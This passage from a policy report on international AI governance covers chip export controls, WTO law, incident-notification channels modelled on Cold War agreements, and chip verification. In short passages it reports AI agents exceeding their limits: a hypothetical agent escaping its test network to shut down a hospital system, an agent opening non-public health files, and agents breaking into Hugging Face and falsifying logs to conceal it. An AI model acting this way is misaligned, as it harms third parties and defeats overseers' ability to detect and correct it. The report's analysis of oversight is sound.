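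All three plans would be hard to enforce against the United States. Its federal government doesn't license frontier models or require audits of them, so the country would probably fail the licensing test that Trager and colleagues describe. Other members could hardly withhold Nvidia's chips from the country where they are designed, and few would ban American AI products. The United States would therefore have to accept the rules voluntarily before it could credibly impose them on other states.

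### The nearest trial: the AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that would have rationed AI chips by country. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes three groups of countries: close allies with almost no restrictions, arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia that were already cut off, and a large group in between.

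The top group had 18 members besides the United States, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and Germany. For most countries in the middle group, the rule set a basic limit of 790 million TPP, the American measure of chip performance, for 2025 to 2027. That is about 50,000 H200s. A government could double its country's limit by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. Small orders, up to about 1,700 such chips a year for each buyer, did not count towards the limit.

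Companies could get more chips by accepting security conditions. A trusted cloud company from the United States or a close ally could build data centres in middle-group countries without using up their quotas, as long as it kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in the top group and no more than 7% in any one middle country. A company based in a middle country could qualify for about 320,000 chips by the end of 2027. Approved data centres had to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and reporting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that the rule also controlled model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and set security requirements for storing advanced AI chips.

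It resembled the three proposals because the US government graded whole countries and offered better terms to those that cooperated. But the United States alone decided the grades and didn't base them on AI safety, so a country could not have moved up by testing models more carefully. Germany was in the top group and Poland in the middle, although both apply the same EU AI Act.

Partners objected quickly. The rule put 10 EU members in the top group and 17 in the middle, although they share a single market. Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore were also in the middle group. The European Commission said it was concerned and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Nvidia and other American companies warned that they would lose customers to foreign rivals.

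Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the decision came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The administration said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

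The limits never applied, so nobody knows whether countries in the middle would have tightened their security, bought Chinese chips or waited for a new president. The episode shows how much governments resent a low grade when they had no say in the criteria. An international body with published standards might meet less resistance, though states would then argue over the standards.

The rule's November 2026 replacement has no general ranking of countries, but it keeps some of the earlier rule's logic. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) points out that about 40 countries already needed licences and that the new rule adds five. Those five countries' access to chips now depends partly on how well their governments enforce export controls, but still not on whether those governments test AI models.

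### What the Gulf states had to promise

The United States began negotiating with individual countries as soon as it dropped the ranking. That week, in May 2025, President Trump visited Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates and announced large AI projects in both. The Emirati plan included a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Under preliminary terms reported at the time, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, ten times what the Biden rule's basic limit would have allowed over three years.

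In return, the UAE promised to bring its national-security rules closer to American ones, prevent the diversion of chips and invest in data centres in the United States. American companies would run much of the Abu Dhabi campus. In November 2025 Washington approved sales of tens of thousands of chips to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, provided the companies met security and reporting requirements. It did not publish those requirements in full.

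These deals are good evidence that some governments will accept intrusive conditions to get chips, but they offer little evidence that anyone will use the power to set those conditions for safety. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, recommended continuing the Gulf partnerships with safeguards to keep the two countries from overtaking the American lead in AI computing. Those safeguards protect an American advantage, and a regulator in Abu Dhabi could satisfy them without testing a model. In 2024 Belfield named the UAE and Saudi Arabia as countries that might resent losing chips for lack of effective frontier AI regulation. The published terms of their deals don't require either country to adopt such regulation.

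### Does the threat survive better substitutes?

Belfield argues that countries can't escape the threat by stockpiling. Chips improve so quickly that old ones stop being competitive within a few years at most, so a frontier developer has to keep buying. He also thought in 2024 that China was years, if not decades, from replacing its foreign suppliers. Huawei's output is still small, which supports his view on the quantity of chips. Epoch AI has since published a much higher estimate of smuggling, which weakens his claim that it was "relatively small and insignificant".

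But most countries don't need enough chips to compete with OpenAI. A government that wants 5,000 chips to run a model in its own language could buy them from Huawei long before Huawei can supply the world. Trager and colleagues note that running a model takes much less computing power than training it. A country could also download an open model and run it on older hardware. The threat of withholding chips is therefore strongest against states with very large ambitions, such as the Gulf monarchies. Their safety rules are also among those that matter most, because a frontier developer could train a model there.

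O'Keefe concedes that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken his plan unless China joined. Exporters could speed up that industry's growth by refusing to sell to many countries, because each refused buyer is a potential customer for Huawei. A certification scheme would drive away fewer buyers than a flat ban, since a buyer might find it cheaper to hire safety inspectors than to switch suppliers.

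### Could safety verdicts become trade weapons?

A government could call a rival's AI rules unsafe as a pretext for protecting its own companies or winning a concession on something else. States have reason to worry about this, because Washington took a share of Nvidia's revenue in return for H20 licences and has discussed chips and rare earths in the same talks with China.

Trager and colleagues would guard against abuse through the organisation's structure. Its board would include states with frontier developers, states without them, technical experts and civil society, and a permanent secretariat would work independently of the members. O'Keefe wants formal procedures to restrain the most powerful members, and peer evaluations would let smaller states help judge larger ones.

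A board can stop an unfair verdict on certification, but it can't make exporters sell chips. Trager and colleagues say that certification would probably be necessary for buying chips but not sufficient, because exporters would keep their other reasons for refusing. A country could spend years building a regulator, get certified and still be refused chips because of an unrelated dispute over, for example, fishing rights. Countries would have a much stronger reason to join the agreement if members promised to approve sales to certified states unless they could show a specific security risk. The United States would find that promise hard to make, since it would lose a bargaining tool.

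### When would a state comply?

Imagine a country with cheap natural gas that wants to build a data centre with 50,000 advanced chips. Its finance ministry expects the project to be worth $1 billion a year with American chips, but only $200 million with the best available substitutes. Complying with the safety checks would cost $150 million a year: $30 million for a regulator, $70 million for better security and $50 million in lost business from customers who dislike inspections. All these figures are invented.

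The ministry isn't sure that either the promise or the threat is real. It sees a 95% chance of getting the chips if the country complies. It also sees a 10% chance of getting them if the country refuses, through smugglers or because an exporter needs a favour. If the country doesn't get them, it will use substitutes. In millions of dollars a year, the expected results are:

- Comply: 0.95 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 200 − 150 = 810
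- Refuse: 0.10 × 1,000 + 0.90 × 200 = 280

The country complies. The table shows what happens if substitutes improve, if the scheme becomes less reliable, or both.

| Project's value with substitutes | Chance of chips if it complies | Chance of chips if it refuses | Expected value if it complies | Expected value if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 95% | 10% | $810 million | $280 million |
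| $700 million | 95% | 10% | $835 million | $730 million |
| $200 million | 70% | 30% | $610 million | $440 million |
| $700 million | 70% | 30% | $760 million | $790 million |

Compliance pays when (p − r) × (V − S) is greater than C. p and r are the chances of getting the chips with and without compliance, V and S are the project's value with American chips and with substitutes, and C is the cost of compliance. In the last row, the left side is 0.4 × $300 million, or $120 million, which is less than the $150 million cost.

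In this example, better substitutes or an unreliable scheme alone would not change the decision, but both together would. Exporting states have little influence over how good Huawei's chips become, but they can make the scheme more reliable by keeping promises to compliant states and catching smugglers. They should also expect some drawbacks that the ministry left out, such as Chinese retaliation against a country that joins.

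Some governments will not accept safety checks in return for access to chips. O'Keefe warns that states may build frontier AI themselves for national security, or be lenient with a company they regard as a national champion. A government that believes its survival depends on a secret military model won't let inspectors examine it to get a cheaper data centre.

### Would poorer states be shut out?

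A country with no AI institute may be unable to show that it supervises AI well, even if nobody there is doing anything dangerous. Even Kenya's institute, which wrote tests for the international network's 2025 exercise, relied on Singapore to run them. If certification required a fully staffed regulator, poor countries could lose access to chips simply because they could not afford one.

To prevent this, the organisation that Trager and colleagues propose would monitor companies on behalf of any state that asked. The state would keep the power to punish violations but would not need its own technical staff. Trager and colleagues point to a precedent in aviation. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016 found a serious safety concern, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, France, Britain and Singapore donated courses, and Kyrgyzstan resolved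 the problem.

Belfield would restrict only large quantities of the most advanced chips. He and his co-authors estimated that these make up less than 1% of all high-end chips, so a university in Nairobi could still buy a few hundred processors. This exemption would probably help more countries than any assistance programme, because most countries will not host a frontier training run in the next several years.

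O'Keefe thinks poorer states will also want something in return, and that they should take the lead in saying what. He acknowledges that many people in the Global South feel nuclear energy's benefit-sharing programmes fell short of their promises, and that China may offer technology with fewer conditions. A country could also accept a shipment of chips and then leave the agreement. Donors could lower that risk by instead offering access to models or to computing capacity in data centres elsewhere, but the recipient would then depend on foreigners who could cut off that access.

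Belfield accepts that critics may attack his agreement, like the nuclear treaty, for allowing some states a powerful technology and denying it to others. He answers that American chip controls already affect the whole world, and that an agreement would at least give excluded states a way in. That is a fair reply for a country such as China, which the controls already target, but less convincing for Kenya or Brazil, which might face a new condition.

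### What trade law allows

World Trade Organization rules generally forbid bans and quotas on exports and require each member to treat all others the same. A state that sold chips only to certified countries would therefore need an exception. Trager and colleagues believe that such restrictions could qualify under either the exception for protecting life and health or the one for national security.

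To use the health exception, a state must show that its measure is necessary and not a disguised way to favour some countries. WTO judges have weighed how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect AI safety to count as an important aim. They say that how much the controls contribute to that aim, and whether there is a reasonable alternative, will depend on how states design the controls.

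A complete ban on chips for any uncertified country might fail, because the exporter has less restrictive options, such as limiting large orders or requiring checks on where the chips are. A limit that applied only to data centres able to train frontier models would be easier to defend. Applying an agreed international standard equally to friends and rivals would also help. The Biden rule would have been hard to defend on this point, since it treated Poland and Germany differently even though both are under the same AI law.

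Under the security exception, a state may take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The United States has long argued that only the state concerned can judge this. WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a panel ruled that it could review whether the exception's conditions were met. It found that the relevant condition, a war or another emergency in international relations, was met in that case. In 2022 another panel found no such emergency behind American tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the United States rejected the ruling.

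The security exception therefore seems better suited to refusing chips to a military rival than to refusing them to Switzerland on the grounds that the Swiss AI regulator has too few staff. In the Swiss case, the exporting state would probably have to rely on the health exception and prove that its rule was necessary and fair. Trager and colleagues also note that lawyers debate whether existing trade agreements cover AI at all, and if they do, separate rules on services may apply to rented computing.

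Even a clear breach of WTO rules might bring no quick penalty. The WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can appeal and leave the dispute without a final ruling. China opened a case against the American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to settle questions of national security. A state that is refused chips might therefore retaliate without waiting for a ruling, for example by restricting minerals that chipmakers need.

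## How would states warn and consult each other about AI incidents?

States would agree on which AI incidents count as serious, name an office in each capital to send and receive warnings, and meet afterwards to work out what happened. They could borrow much of the design from older agreements on nuclear accidents and encounters between warships. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. The channel was not working in mid-November, and neither government appears to have announced since then that it is working.

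### The parts of a mechanism

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes its practice network and shuts down the booking system of a hospital in Osaka. The American and Japanese governments would need to have settled several things beforehand.

The trigger is the rule that determines when a government must send a warning. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes analysts who expect different triggers. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge suggests that a likely one is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. An agent that reads a private database and damages nothing would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. A low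 trigger produces many notices, which busy officials may stop reading, while a high one means governments learn about dangerous behaviour only after it has hurt someone. Governments could require an urgent notice for actual harm and a monthly list of lesser intrusions.

The content of the notice should be short, because the sender will know little in the first hours. Japanese officials would need to know:

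- what happened, when and to which systems
- which model and company were involved
- whether the agent is still active, and which network addresses it is using
- what the Americans have done to stop it
- what the Americans don't yet know.

An explanation of why the agent did it can wait for a later report.

A deadline for warning other states needs a defined starting point. "Within 24 hours" could mean 24 hours after the incident, after the company noticed it, or after the company told its government. The agreement should also set deadlines for updates, since otherwise a government could meet the first deadline with one vague sentence and send nothing more.

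The contact point is an office that answers day and night. Triolo thinks it would need technical staff, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly, so the staff need a way to reach a president at any hour. They also need practice. In 2008 Slovenia used a form meant for exercises to warn some of its neighbours about a leak at a nuclear plant.

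A follow-up meeting, perhaps within 30 days, lets technical staff compare records and agree on what to change. Confidentiality rules limit who may read the notice and what they may use it for. Triolo expects the durability of a US-China channel to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

### The hotline, the two navies and the nuclear convention

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in a memorandum of 20 June 1963, after important messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis the previous autumn. Each government promised to keep its end of the line working continuously and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, but neither had to send anything. Messages went by teleprinter, and each side wrote in its own language. The line's first serious use came in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours.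 After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were going to help it. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the aircraft were joining the war. The hotline helped because Johnson chose to explain what the aircraft were doing, and an AI channel built only on this model would not require governments to share information about an incident.

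American and Soviet warships often harassed each other in the 1960s and sometimes collided. Under the Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972, captains had to use agreed signals, keep clear of the other navy's ships and not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at them. The governments also had to warn sailors of dangerous exercises, normally three to five days ahead, exchange information about collisions through naval attachés, and hold a review every year. Naval officers ran the reviews and could discuss individual encounters in detail. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the officers mostly kept meeting through the 1980s, when relations were poor. The agreement couldn't stop a deliberate confrontation, and in February 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. States could hold a similar yearly review for AI and adopt their own signals, for instance by requiring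 test agents to carry a marker that identifies who runs them.

The Soviet Union acknowledged the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl only after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted that year in response, requires its members to notify other states "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), if an accident may send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border. They must give the time, place and nature of the accident, add details as they learn them and answer requests for consultation. Each member names a contact point that is always available. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. When the Fukushima plant failed in March 2011, Japanese officials informed the IAEA on the first day and the agency passed the news on, but its director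 soon asked Japan for faster and fuller information. The convention doesn't define "forthwith" in hours, so it is hard to prove that a government was late.

A convention on AI incidents would depend more on the reporting state's honesty than the convention on nuclear accidents does. Other countries' instruments will eventually detect a large release of radiation, but an AI agent that enters a foreign computer may leave nothing that shows which country it came from.

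### The US-China channel in 2026

American and Chinese officials first discussed an emergency line for AI in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). At talks in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and changed the subject to export controls. Officials revived the idea in May 2026, alarmed by the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model.

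On 20 September, just after meeting China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. China's state news agency mentioned only issues "relating to AI", as Sedensky reported in *Bessent* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip controls. That omission probably made it easier for China to accept.

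Trump and Xi agreed to the channel in Washington later that week. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) appears to reprint the American text, which closely matches the list of outcomes in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Both texts list a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Xinhua adds that the two armed forces will conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

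The American text uses the term "SI incidents", for super intelligence, while the Chinese text uses "AI incidents". The White House said the leaders had agreed on the new term, but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. An official who took "super intelligence" literally might not report an accident with a fairly ordinary model, so the two sides need a shared definition of an incident. Neither text defines an incident, sets a deadline or names an office.

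On 10 November, Bessent added that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But just before the leaders met, VOA cited a Reuters report that the notification mechanism was not yet operational. Communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Such contact can work well while Bessent and He are in their jobs and available, but it is a poor way to handle a technical emergency in the middle of the night.

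#### What each side reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi both favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's account, in which Xi said the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control". The two accounts are compatible mainly because both are general.

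The exchange of testing methods that Bessent had expected does not appear in either side's reported account. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* summarises the Chinese statement as a call for greater coordination on AI safety risks. The officials may have exchanged something privately, but outsiders cannot tell which tests they discussed or whether they shared any results.

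The largest difference concerns military decisions. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview he also said, more narrowly, that no "major military operation" should start without a person. The broader statement would cover a system that picks the target for a single drone, but the narrower one might not. Xinhua's sentence about human control doesn't mention the military.

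According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A person would then be "involved" but might approve everything. In 2024 the two countries agreed only to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, so the new understanding would go much further if Beijing reads it as Bessent does.

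The Straits Times also reported after the Shenzhen meeting that the scope and operation of the incident mechanism were still unclear. It said the two sides had agreed in principle to "explore" one, which is weaker than the September promise to establish one.

Their next opportunity is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year. The Insider's *Трамп исключил глав МВФ и Всемирного банка из числа участников саммита G20* (2026), from early December, covers who is invited and does not mention AI incidents. If the governments named their contact offices or exchanged a test message at the summit, that would be better evidence of progress than another promise of a channel.

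### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent opened the files.

The table shows when the company would have had to report under three possible deadlines. Each deadline runs from the day the company learned of the incident, which could be any day in August.

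| Deadline | Notice due if OpenAI learned on 1 August | Notice due if OpenAI learned on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 2 August | 1 September |
| 72 hours | 4 August | 3 September |
| 15 days | 16 August | 15 September |

With a 72-hour deadline, Australia would have heard 7 to 37 days earlier. A 15-day deadline might have made no difference, because a company that learned of the incident on or after 26 August could have waited until 10 September and still met the deadline.

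Australian officials could have used those days to close the weakness, check whether anyone else had used it and look for the same fault on other government sites. If the portal kept its access logs for 60 days (an invented figure), the record of what the agent did on 18 June would have disappeared on 17 August. Officials could have saved it if they were warned on 4 August, but not if they were warned on 3 September.

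But most of the delay came before OpenAI knew of the incident. The company took between 44 and 74 days to learn of it, and no deadline that starts on discovery could have shortened that. A duty to notify would therefore work better alongside a duty to look for incidents. Developers could be required to review, within a week, what their agents did on outside systems, and then to report any incident within 72 hours. Under that rule, Australia would have known of this intrusion by 28 June, 74 days earlier than it did, if the review had caught it. Reviewers would also need logs that agents can't alter. In a separate incident, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, VOA reports.

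OpenAI told the Australian government directly. Under a duty between states, the company would first report to the US government, perhaps within 72 hours, and the US government would then have another 24 hours to tell Australia. Direct notice is faster, so an agreement could accept it as long as the company sends its own government a copy. The official route matters more when a company doesn't know whom to contact or would rather not make contact itself. For example, an American developer whose AI agent had opened files in a Chinese ministry might want the US government to notify China.

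### Existing duties to report

Some developers already have to report serious incidents to a government. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to do so "without undue delay", and the voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines in days.

| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
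| California's Senate Bill 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A state office | 72 hours |

The audit law in Illinois comes with incident reporting too. There is no general federal duty to report AI incidents.

A developer could follow all these laws without having to report an intrusion abroad like the Medicare one. California counts an incident if a loss of control over a model causes death or injury, if a catastrophic risk materialises, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. Opening files on a health portal probably meets none of these conditions. The EU's definition includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, which might cover private health data, but this portal was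 in Australia.

Officials who receive an incident report have no duty under these laws to warn a foreign government. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the European Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. The EU could use this to exchange incident reports with Britain or Japan without changing the Act. California's law lets officials pass reports to the federal government but doesn't mention foreign governments.

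Triolo argues that the United States and China would both need domestic reporting systems before they could notify each other, and neither has a complete one. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. These deadlines are much shorter than the American ones, but the rules are written for the operator of the network that suffered the incident, so they may not apply to a Chinese developer whose model breaks into a computer in Brazil.

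### Why a government might stay silent

A government may hesitate to report an AI incident because a warning can help a rival. If the United States explains how an agent got into a power company, it also tells China how to get in. If it learned of the incident by spying on a Chinese network, the notice could also reveal the spying. Negotiators could reduce this risk by requiring the sender to describe the effects and the immediate danger, but not the method, until the system's owner has repaired it.

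Embarrassment and legal risk also discourage reports. A company might face lawsuits, a fall in its share price or a ban in the country it warned. Its government may want to protect it, especially if the company is important to national security. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a radioactive form of ruthenium, and no state accepted responsibility. Several studies pointed to a Russian nuclear site, but Russia denied that it was the source.

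A government may also refuse to talk because it is angry or suspects a trick. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had shared a telephone link for years. An automatic notice between technical offices is less likely to be refused than a call between ministers, because nobody has to decide whether answering looks weak.

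Failure to report an incident is sometimes an honest mistake, because in the first hours a company may not know whether an AI agent, a criminal or a faulty update caused the damage. The agreement should therefore let governments send notices marked "unconfirmed" and withdraw them without penalty. Early warnings are worth some false alarms, though partners will respond more slowly to a government that sends dozens of them.

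States could agree that an incident notice is not an admission of fault, and that the recipient may not use it in trade talks or as grounds for an export ban. The recipient could still act on evidence it finds itself. China would have particular reason to want this clause, because it might otherwise expect the United States to respond to a notice about a Chinese model by tightening chip controls.

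People inside companies also need protection, because they often know about an incident before any government does. California's law protects certain employees who report serious dangers from AI, and the EU's whistleblower rules cover breaches of the AI Act. American aviation is more generous to people who report their own errors. Since the 1970s, pilots have been able to report theirs to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator normally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, but crimes and accidents are excluded. An AI scheme could similarly waive the fine for the mistake itself when a developer promptly reports an agent's intrusion, unless the developer knowingly let it continue.

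## What would hold the agreements together without a global authority?

States can keep an agreement without an enforcer if they would lose more than they gain by breaking it, which depends largely on how soon their partners notice. The partners also need something valuable to withhold, such as recognition of audits, chip licences or shared information. A small common body could help with some tasks, especially tracking chips across borders. But even strong international agencies depend on their members to find and punish hidden violations.

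### When does breaking a promise pay?

Game theorists use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to study promises that nobody can enforce. For example, suppose two states have promised each other not to sell AI chips to a certain buyer, and each year each state decides in secret whether to keep its promise. If both keep it, each gets a reward, R, of 3 points. If only one sells, it gets the temptation payoff, T, of 5 points, and the other gets nothing. If both sell, each gets the punishment payoff, P, of 1 point. In any single year, a state does better by selling, whatever the other does. Over many years, it may do better by keeping its promise, because the other state can stop cooperating after discovering a breach.

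The result depends on how much a government cares about the future. The discount factor, d, is the value today of a point received next year. Doubts about the agreement's survival also lower d. If a government sees a one-in-five chance each year that the agreement will collapse for some other reason, its d can't sensibly be above 0.8.

Suppose a breach goes unnoticed for k years, and the partner then never cooperates again. In today's value, the state's total payoffs are:

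- Keep the promise: R / (1 − d)
- Break it: [T × (1 − d^k) + P × d^k] / (1 − d)

Keeping the promise is at least as good for a state as breaking it if d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P). With these payoffs, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5.

| Years before the partner notices (k) | Lowest d at which the promise holds | Total for breaking it when d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 12.2 |
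| 3 | 0.79 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 16.8 |

A government with a d of 0.8 gets 15 points in total if it keeps its promise, so it will stay honest if its partner takes three years to notice a breach, but not if it takes four. Slow detection weakens an agreement just as impatience does, but partners can do more about it, because they can count chips more often but can't postpone each other's elections. They have less time to notice a breach when the temptation is larger. If selling were worth 9 points instead of 5, the same government would stay honest only if its partner noticed within a year.

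The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. It assumes that partners eventually discover every breach and never accuse anyone wrongly, but real evidence is often ambiguous. It treats each state as one decision-maker, although a company may smuggle chips without its government's knowledge. It also has only two players, with equal power. In a larger group, each member may hope that another will punish a cheat, and a small state can do little to punish the United States. The threat of permanent retaliation is also hard to believe, because the retaliating state would lose 2 points a year too.

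The most serious simplification is that the payoffs never change. If a secret AI project gave one state a lasting military or technological lead, that state might no longer care about losing its partners' cooperation. No later punishment would then deter it, so its partners would have to discover the project before it succeeded.

### What could partners check?

The evidence a state needs to check a partner's compliance depends on what the partner promised. If a state doubts a foreign audit, it can repeat some of the tests. If it suspects a partner of hiding an incident, it may find traces in its own computer logs. Compliance with chip export controls is harder to check because chips are small, valuable and easy to move. Most research on verification is about chips.

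*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates the feasibility of dozens of methods, and any ratings in the table come from it. "High" means that Scher and Thiergart see no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means that a method needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. The lead times cover design and introduction. They are optimistic because they assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of them.

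| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What a state claims to have | Possible now | Low, since the state decides what to reveal |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | High, under 1 year | A regulator learns companies' purchases and sites |
| Location checks by timed signals | Roughly where a chip is | High, 2–4 years | Low, since nobody has to visit |
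| Inspections that count chips | Whether the declared chips are present | High, under 1 year | Foreigners enter the building but needn't see any code |
| Satellites | Construction and cooling equipment at large sites | High, under 1 year | The observed state can't refuse, but reveals only what is visible from above |
| Electricity data | Large, steady power use | Utilities already hold the data | Utilities must share customers' records |
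| Intelligence | Hidden sites and secret projects | Already in use | Sharing the evidence may expose the source |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost anything employees know | High, under 1 year | Staff may reveal commercial or state secrets |

Scher and Thiergart note that states can often make up for missing technology by allowing more access. A state that won't wait four years for location checks could let inspectors in now, which would bring earlier detection but give up more privacy.

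#### Declarations and registries

A declaration proves little by itself, but it makes cheating easier to prove later. If a state declares 40,000 chips at a site and inspectors count 43,000, they can show that the state left 3,000 out of its declaration.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, shows how detailed declarations could be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require each state to list its chip clusters within 120 days and update the list at least every 90 days. The list would give the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. States would announce any transfer 14 days ahead. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified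 its destruction, so a company couldn't report chips as scrap and then sell them.

An international registry would work best for new chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, according to Scher and Thiergart, so officials could record each chip before it leaves the plant. Finding the millions of chips already in use is much harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The rest, about 3.4 million, belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Even a known owner may have dozens of sites, so these records don't show where the chips are.

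#### Location checks

A location check measures how quickly a chip responds to a message. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. It could be in Singapore but not in Shenzhen. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the response, but can't make it seem closer.

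The chip proves its identity by signing the answer with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. If someone extracts that key, a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur can answer in the chip's place while the chip works in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would resist a well-resourced government with physical access. They propose sealing each chip in a tamper-proof box with a small secure processor. They rate this proposal as medium feasibility, with a lead time of two to five years. Each state would also have to trust that the others had not built a secret way into the box.

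These doubts matter less when the likely cheat is a smuggling ring rather than a state. A trading company that moves 200 servers from Malaysia to China may lack the skill to extract 1,600 keys. Location checks could therefore help enforce today's chip controls before the checks are good enough to monitor a treaty between rivals.

#### Inspections

Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre and check the identity numbers of a random sample against the registry. Cameras and checks at the doors would then show whether chips leave between visits. Arms control offers a model for limiting what inspectors learn. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet monitors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving certain former missile factories but could not go inside.

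Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Scher and Thiergart describe dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones between groups. These groups can still run finished text models, but they can't efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code, although the limit would also obstruct legitimate work on images and video. The alternative is to rerun part of a company's declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. That would give a more direct answer but require access to the company's code and perhaps the model itself, which are among its most valuable secrets.

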